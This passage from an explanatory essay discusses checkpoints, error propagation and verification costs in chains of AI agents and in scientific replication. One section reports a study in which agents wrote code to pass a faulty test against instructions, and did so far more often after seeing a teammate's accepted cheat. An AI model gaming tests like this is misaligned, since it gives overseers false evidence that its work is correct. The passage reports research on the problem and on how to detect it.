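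The amount of work in each step can also vary. In another experiment, the researchers linked 16 mathematics problems so that each answer fed into the next problem. GPT-6 Astra got every answer right in 64 of 70 chains when it did all 16 problems in one go, and in all 70 when it did one problem at a time and checked each answer itself. The second method used about two and a half times as many input tokens per chain, 3,217 instead of 1,311. If a few failures are acceptable, a capable model may not need intermediate checks on a task this short.

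### Are the errors independent?

The law assumes the same error rate at every step, which is realistic for some tasks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), AI models solved a disk-moving puzzle one move at a time, and the error rate per move stayed stable as the number of disks grew. But each agent was given the solution strategy in its instructions, so it didn't have to work out a plan the way a researcher would have to.

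A model that performs many steps in a row may become less reliable. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) found higher error rates in 48-step calculations than in 24-step ones. When a model received steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate returned to the level of the short task. Either the shorter list or the absence of the model's earlier reasoning could explain this. A checkpoint may therefore also make later steps more reliable, if the next worker starts afresh from a result that has passed the check.

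Long chains sometimes succeed more often than the law predicts. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents carry out long sequences of requests to software services, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 94.9% of segments when it did them separately. If errors were independent, it would complete about 35% of 20-segment chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the difference may come from more lenient grading, because the chain tests didn't recheck every earlier segment. The model's successes also tended to cluster, so if it handled the early part of a workflow, it usually handled the rest.

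Agents also tend to make more errors after their first one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 2,518 agent runs in which agents that had gone wrong often didn't recover and seldom noticed their own mistakes. This supports the law's assumption that a chain doesn't repair itself. Further errors in the same segment don't add work, because a perfect check would reject the segment anyway.

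Zhao and colleagues also give limits on the average cost when the error rate varies. If the chance of a first error always stays between two rates, whatever happened before, the average cost lies between the costs that the law gives for those rates. With c = 1 and a check every ten steps, an error rate that varies between 1% and 5% gives an average cost between 1.22 and 1.84 per useful step.

This range applies only if the upper rate also holds after a rollback, which it may not, because a hard step may fail every time. Suppose 99 of every 100 steps always succeed and the remaining one always fails. The average error rate is 1%, but the chain never gets past the hard step, however often the workers retry it. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply between points in a chain, although not to this extreme.

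Toueg and Babaoğlu recognised this limitation in *On the Optimum Checkpoint Selection Problem* (1983), noting that rollback works only against temporary failures. It applies to AI agents too. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a system that returns an agent to an earlier state when it gets stuck. According to the system's instructions, the agent will fail in the same way again if the saved state already contains the obstacle, so the system looks for a state without it and counts how often it has tried each checkpoint. Another option is to give the step to a different model or a person after several failures.

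### Rollback in research

In research, even an expensive check can be wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 scientific claims, 3.4% of the positive results that passed one replication were false. If a project builds on ten such findings, there is a 29% chance that at least one is false. Requiring each finding to pass a second replication reduces this chance to about 2%, but 36% of true findings would fail at least one of the two replications.

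Verdicts can also come late. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2018) shows that a delay doesn't change the best interval between checkpoints as long as the computer keeps every checkpoint. The delay adds the same loss to each error, however often the computer saves its work. If an AI chain makes an error every 100 steps on average and continues for 1,000 steps before anyone notices, it wastes about ten steps for every useful one. Pausing the chain until the verdict arrives avoids this waste but may take months or years, since the replications in the cancer biology project took almost four years on average.

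A system that keeps only the most recent checkpoints can lose the last correct one before anyone discovers the error. Aupy and colleagues give the example of a large computer that keeps three checkpoints and has an error about every nine hours, which is detected after 17 or 18 minutes on average. If saving takes ten minutes, the best interval between checkpoints is about 100 minutes, and the risk of having to restart a ten-day job from the beginning is about 1 in 2,600. If saving takes one minute, the best interval falls below 35 minutes, and the risk rises to about one in two, because three checkpoints cover much less time. A chain of AI workers can avoid this problem fairly easily by keeping old versions of text and code, which take little space, but this helps only if someone can find out where the error began.

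Unlike a program, experimental materials may be impossible to return to an earlier state. If an experiment on tumours in mice goes wrong, the researchers have to buy new mice and wait for new tumours to grow. Toueg and Babaoğlu's model includes restoration work after every failure. With e = 0.01 and c = 1, restoration work equal to 50 steps raises the total work per useful step from 1.22 to 1.74, although the best interval is still 9 steps.

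Some work can't be undone. An excavation destroys the layers of soil it digs through, and a patient can't untake an experimental drug. A later check can still show that something went wrong, but researchers have to check the plan before they begin, even if the formula would allow a longer interval.

Toueg and Babaoğlu also allow for tasks of different lengths and for checkpoints that take longer in some places than in others. Their algorithm places checkpoints to minimize the expected completion time. Research projects often need this generality, because there may be no convenient point for a check until an experiment ends.

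### When is a check not worth buying?

The checkpoint law assumes that every accepted result must be right. If an error does only limited damage, skipping a check can be cheaper. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, give a rule for a worker that receives input from an earlier worker. A check on that input is worth buying only if

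price of the check ≤ L × m × (1 − g) × d

Here L is the loss from passing on a wrong result, m is the chance that the input is already wrong, g is the chance that the worker introduces a new error, and d is the share of inherited errors that the check catches. The factor 1 − g appears because catching an old error doesn't help if the worker then makes a new one.

Suppose a wrong result causes a loss of $100, 10% of inputs are wrong, the worker introduces an error 5% of the time, and the check catches 80% of inherited errors. The check is then worth up to 100 × 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.8 = $7.60. An $11 human review would be worthwhile only if the loss were at least about $145. If the loss were $100 but only 1% of inputs were wrong, the check would be worth at most 76 cents.

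The same reasoning applies to choosing between checks. If automatic tests catch 80% of inherited errors for 10 cents, and a human review catches 90% for $11, the review costs $10.90 more. In the example above, catching the extra errors saves only 95 cents, so the tests are the better choice.

A check can also become less useful without anyone noticing. Anand and Singh consider a test program that misses more errors when a tool it depends on is faulty. If the program catches 80% of errors when the tool works and 20% when it doesn't, and both cases are equally likely, it catches 50% on average. As the chance of a fault rises, using an independent reviewer may become the better choice. If the reviewer costs more than the errors it would prevent, it may be best not to check at all.

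Applying the rule separately to each step of a long chain can be misleading, because skipping checks makes later inputs less reliable. Suppose each worker introduces an error 1% of the time, a wrong result costs $100 at every step, and a $5 check catches half of inherited errors. If every worker uses the check, about 2% of results are wrong in the long run. Under the rule, a single check is then worth 98 cents, so $5 looks far too expensive. But if nobody checks, almost every result is eventually wrong, and the loss approaches $100 per step. Checking every step costs about $7 per step, including the loss from the remaining errors.

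The solution is to raise the estimated chance that the input is wrong after each unchecked step. In this example, a $5 check becomes worthwhile when that chance reaches about 10%, which takes 11 steps if the chain starts from a correct result. With this change, the rule leads to occasional checks instead of none.

Anand and Singh tested their results almost entirely on simulated chains, so the rule shows how to weigh the costs but doesn't provide real error or catch rates. A team would have to measure those on its own work. The loss L is especially hard to estimate in research, because it depends on how much future work will rely on the result.

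## Can checks in a chain be better placed or made cheaper?

The checkpoint law assumes that a check is equally likely to find an error made one step ago or fifty. This is realistic for chains of arithmetic, where a wrong number stays wrong. But in many chains, later workers turn a result into something else, which makes the error harder to find, so the placement of checks matters as well as their number.

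### Errors that become harder to find

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) planted errors in a chain of four AI agents that writes financial reports. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a report, and a reviewer checks that the report is consistent. Each later agent receives only the previous agent's text, so only the researcher has the filings.

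Suppose the researcher reports a company's costs as $71.2 billion when the figure in the filing is $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates that costs rose by 8.3%, the writer blames supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves. With the correct figure, costs fell by about 4%, so the writer has explained an increase that didn't happen. Before the analyst uses the figure, a checker can catch the error by looking up one number in the filing. To catch it in the finished report, the checker has to work out which two figures the 8.3% came from, find them in the filings and redo the calculation.

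Singh and Pawar changed 346 figures in the researcher's output, shifting dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. They then compared three arrangements:

| Checks | Planted errors that survived | Reports free of planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 18.6% |
| At the end only | 58.4% | 20.0% |
| At every handover | 16.2% | 68.6% |

The first of the three handover checks caught 75.4% of the errors. The other two raised the total only to 76.9%.

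The comparison exaggerates the effect of placement, because the handover checks passed corrections to the next agent, while nobody could correct the errors flagged by the check at the end. Another of Singh and Pawar's experiments gives a fairer measure, since it applied the same checkers to the text at every stage. GPT-4o, which had to judge by plausibility alone, flagged 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the final report. For a program that compared the numbers with known answers, the share fell from 91.9% to 67.1%. Some of this decline may be harmless, because later agents leave some figures out.

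Singh and Pawar advise against spending money on the last handover check, which caught only 10.7% of the 346 errors. But only about a quarter of the errors were still in the text by then. The check flagged more than 40% of those, so its low overall rate doesn't show that errors in finished prose are almost impossible to find.

Catching an error also didn't always lead to a correct report, because in about a third of the cases the next agent removed the wrong figure without putting in the right one. Mainly because of these gaps, the reports averaged 3.93 out of 5 for consistency, compared with 4.44 with a check at the end. The grader didn't have the true figures, so it gave no credit for accuracy.

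The handover checks took less than a second in total because a program compared the numbers with answers it already had. A team with those answers wouldn't need the researcher, so a real check would have to search the filings. The experiment also used older models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all the errors were numbers planted at the first stage. Singh and Pawar didn't test the alternative of attaching a source to every figure, which would let a later checker look up the figure there.

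Still, the reason for checking early applies more widely. If a step discards the evidence that a checker needs, the best time to check is just before that step, even if the checkpoint law gives a longer interval.

### Choosing which steps to check

In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) planted faults in single steps of more than 100 AI workflows for mathematics, coding and following instructions, and measured how much each fault lowered the accuracy of the final answer. Faults in the last step did the most harm, followed by faults in the first. Faults in the middle did less harm because later steps often corrected them, but they did more in steps that combined many earlier results. When the budget doesn't cover checking every step, they therefore check the last step first, then the first step, and then the middle steps with the most inputs.

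Singh and Pawar would check the start of the chain first, but they planted every error there, so their results don't cover mistakes that later agents make. Ro and colleagues measured the damage from a fault at any step, and no later step can repair a wrong final answer. The checkers in Ro and colleagues' study could also revise what they checked. A check at the end is therefore a good use of a small budget if the checker still has the evidence to judge the result and can send it back. Otherwise the team should check earlier.

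The choice of checking method also affects cost and accuracy. Ro and colleagues tested several methods, including asking a model to criticise its own answer, asking a larger model to do it, and having several models debate. A single check cost up to 53 times as much as producing the answer. The most expensive method wasn't always the most accurate, and some checks made the results worse. Sherlock uses a small model to pick a method for each task, based on the expected gain in accuracy minus a penalty for cost. Accuracy was 18.3% higher on average than without checks. A model with only 8 billion parameters did most of the work in these tests, so stronger models may gain less.

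### Working ahead while a check is pending

Sherlock also starts later steps before the check on an earlier one has finished. If the check then changes the earlier result, the system rolls back the work that depended on it. The average cost of this is

expected waste = chance that the check fails × cost of everything run in the meantime

Suppose a check takes as long as five steps, each step costs $1 and one check in ten fails. Working ahead while the check runs saves the time of five steps if the check passes. If it fails, $5 of work is wasted, which averages 50 cents per check. Working ahead cut the average time to a fully checked answer by 48.7% on coding tasks, and by 21.9% and 30.6% on the other two sets of tasks.

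If a correction changes only the wording, the later work can stay. Sherlock checks for this by measuring how similar the old and new texts are. The method worked fairly well for written instructions but was no better than chance for code and mathematics, where one changed digit can make a calculation wrong while leaving the text almost identical. Sherlock therefore always redoes the later work for code and mathematics.

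In research, the wait for a check's result can be far longer. The average cancer biology replication took nearly four years, in which time a chain that completes one step a minute would take almost two million steps. If all of those steps depend on a claim that has a 36% chance of being false, as in the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the expected waste is more than 700,000 steps. Faster workers would waste even more because they do more before the result arrives. But stopping would delay the work by nearly four years, which is a greater loss if the claim turns out to be true. A sensible compromise is to continue with work that would be useful either way and set a limit on the rest, as Sherlock's users can.

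Rollback is also harder in research because nobody keeps a complete list of what depends on a result. Sherlock can discard every dependent step automatically, whereas scientists have to notice that a finding has failed and reconsider their own work. They often don't do this, and Errington and colleagues point out that researchers continue to cite many retracted papers. AI workers could avoid this problem by recording which earlier results each new result uses.

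### Checking a long document claim by claim

A long report may contain dozens of claims, so a single verdict on the whole document is little help in deciding which parts are safe to build on. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had an AI model attempt each task ten times and then used the same model to check individual claims in the resulting reports, spreadsheets and code. The checker could open the source files and run calculations, but it didn't have the right answers.

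One copy of the model checks claims on which the attempts disagree, and another looks for errors in claims they share. A third copy reads both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and corrects it. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the task is to find a company's revenue for 2025. Two attempts give $100 million, from a draft report, and a third gives $120 million, from the final report. The first checker finds that the final report replaced the draft, and the second finds that the amounts are in euros, so a majority vote would have got both the number and the currency wrong.

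Zhang and colleagues also analysed 1,692 claims from Claude Opus 4.8's work on banking, law and consulting tasks. When all ten attempts at a claim agreed, they were wrong 34% of the time. Ten attempts with independent errors would almost never agree on the same wrong figure. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right for 74% of claims, but the most common answer was right for only 47%. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign of where to check, but unanimous answers are wrong too often to justify skipping a check.

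Across five benchmarks, the full method raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score from 49.6 to 56.1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 47.2 to 53.4. Choosing the best attempt cost $3.92 per task with Claude and $1.44 with Gemini, and correcting that attempt cost about three times as much as choosing it. The ten attempts add about $4 each, since the project's roughly 26,000 attempts cost more than $100,000. The whole procedure therefore costs more than ten times as much as doing the task once, for a gain of about six points.

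Errors shared by all ten attempts remained the hardest to catch. On the banking, law and consulting tasks, the checker never rejected a claim that all ten had right, but it approved many that all ten had wrong. In about 70% of these cases, it had confirmed a correct intermediate result and missed an error in a later step. Zhang and colleagues then let the model write new checking instructions based on its graded failures, which raised scores further on tasks it hadn't seen. One instruction was not to treat a recalculation that matches the ten attempts as confirmation. This method requires practice tasks with known answers, which are scarce in research.

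### When workers can see rejected work

The checkpoint law assumes that a rejected result has no further effect, because the worker discards it and tries again with the same chance of error. But AI agents working in teams often share a record of their attempts, and a bad attempt can influence the other agents.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or give up and report the faulty test. The main results, all for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, come from several of the experiments:

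| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had judged | 34% |

The AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. One likely reason is that the record contained a method that passed the faulty test, which no honest solution could pass.

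Correcting a wrong verdict afterwards helped only partly. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68%. Warnings worked much better before a verdict. After a teammate warned that the test was faulty, 20% of agents cheated if the record gave no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82% if it marked the cheat as accepted.

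Letting agents see rejected work can also lead to more bad work being accepted. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 1% of cheats and never rejects honest work. If agents cheat 7% of the time, about one in 1,300 accepted results is a cheat. If seeing rejected cheats raises the cheating rate to 34%, about one in 200 accepted results is a cheat. Each accepted cheat then makes further cheating much more likely.

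Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might help, but nobody has tested this, and deleting every failure would also remove honest failures that others could learn from. Another option is to start afresh after a checkpoint. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

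If a checkpoint can only accept or reject, and a faulty test rejects every correct solution, workers who have to keep trying until something passes can also get through only by cheating. Workers therefore need a way to report that the test or the task is at fault, and someone has to investigate. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see a cheat that had been accepted, but such reports are useless if the system treats them as ordinary failures.

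These results may not carry over to other kinds of work. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

### Sharing data, code and materials

Researchers can make their results easier to check by keeping and sharing what a checker would otherwise have to rebuild. According to the accepted manuscript of *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, by Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, analysts in the SCORE project precisely reproduced 77% of papers with shared data and code, 43% of those with shared data but no code, and 11% of those whose datasets had to be rebuilt. For 63% of the papers with both data and code, the analysts got the published results by doing little more than running the code.

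Sharing may not cause the whole difference, since careful authors may be more willing to share. Journals that require sharing may also check the results themselves. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* reports that the proportion of sampled journals that require authors to share data rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in 2025, so a study of newer papers might find higher rates.

Authors do most of the work of sharing their files, because they have to tidy them and explain what each variable means. Errington and colleagues note that some researchers see risks and little reward in sharing. The work is much harder if authors wait until someone asks, because they may have moved on to other projects years before. AI agents can save their data, code and logs as they work, which should take very little extra work.

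Physical materials are harder to share. For 136 of its 193 experiments, the cancer biology project needed materials that no company or public collection supplied, and the original authors offered to share them for only 94 of those experiments. A laboratory that deposits a sample with a collection such as Addgene, which stores and distributes plasmids, has to send it only once.

Sharing data or materials doesn't help with errors in them. If the original team mislabelled its cells, another laboratory that uses the same cells may get the same misleading result.

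### Reviewing the plan before the experiment

Reviewing a plan costs much less than repeating an experiment, and it can expose a flaw before anyone pays for the animals. In a format called Registered Reports, a journal reviews the plan first and agrees to publish the study whatever the result. The cancer biology project used this format, and its reviewers asked for changes to all 32 plans they received and rejected two.

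A registered plan also makes the result easier to judge, because a checker can see which analyses the team intended to run. Without one, a significant result may be the best of ten attempts, nine of which the team never mentioned. Errington and colleagues cite a comparison in which the main result was negative in 56% of Registered Reports but only 4% of ordinary articles. If studies have 80% power, at most 80% of them should find an effect, even when every hypothesis is true. Ordinary articles reported a positive result 96% of the time, so many negative results are probably never published. Some of the gap between the two formats may exist because researchers choose Registered Reports for more doubtful hypotheses.

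In this format, authors have to write a full protocol and wait for approval, which took months in the cancer project. Reviewers have to read the study twice. By late 2021, more than 300 journals offered the format. In research done on computers, the plan can be part of the code. Before each experiment, Vaid registered the sample size, the analysis code and a predicted range of results.

Reviewers of a plan can't foresee how cells or animals will behave, so the cancer project often had to change plans that experts had approved. Registering a plan also doesn't prevent chance results or invented data, and a team may have looked at the results before registering its plan. AI agents make this last problem worse because they can run an experiment in minutes and write the plan afterwards. To rule this out, someone else has to withhold the data or test questions until the agent has registered its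 plan.

### Breaking an argument into parts

Before checking a research paper, a reader has to work out which claims depend on which evidence. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) proposes that authors publish this structure alongside the paper as a "blueprint", a diagram of claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions with links showing what supports or contradicts what. The idea comes from Lean projects, in which mathematicians divide a long proof into small statements that different people can work on. A reviewer could examine one claim and its evidence, attach an objection to it and leave the rest to others. Software could flag any claim that the author marks as supported but doesn't link to evidence.

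The author does the extra work once, and every later checker saves time. If a blueprint takes ten hours to write and saves each checker two, five checkers together save as much time as the author spent. A paper with three reviewers and few other careful readers wouldn't reach five, but a result that many AI workers build on might easily reach it. These hours are only an illustration, because Ma has built a prototype but hasn't measured how long a blueprint takes to write or how much time it saves.

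In a Lean project, the kernel checks whether each part is right, but nothing comparable can check whether an experiment supports a claim. A blueprint also can't show that the data are wrong. An author can hide the weakest part of an argument inside one large step, or use AI to generate a convincing blueprint for a false claim.

Dividing the review among several people can also leave gaps. Ma argues that science's old filters no longer work because papers used to take a lot of work to produce, now take little, and still take a lot of work to check. The conclusion needs all three premises, so three reviewers could each approve one without anyone checking whether together they support the conclusion. Ma's prototype has a special element for such joint arguments, but someone still has to review that element.

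Ma also argues that AI checkers find too few errors in ordinary papers, partly because the structure of an argument is hard to see in prose. The CRED results have since weakened this point, because the best verifier found almost all single planted errors without blueprints. Blueprints may therefore be more useful to people who audit a sample of the papers AI has passed, since their time is the more expensive part of the check.
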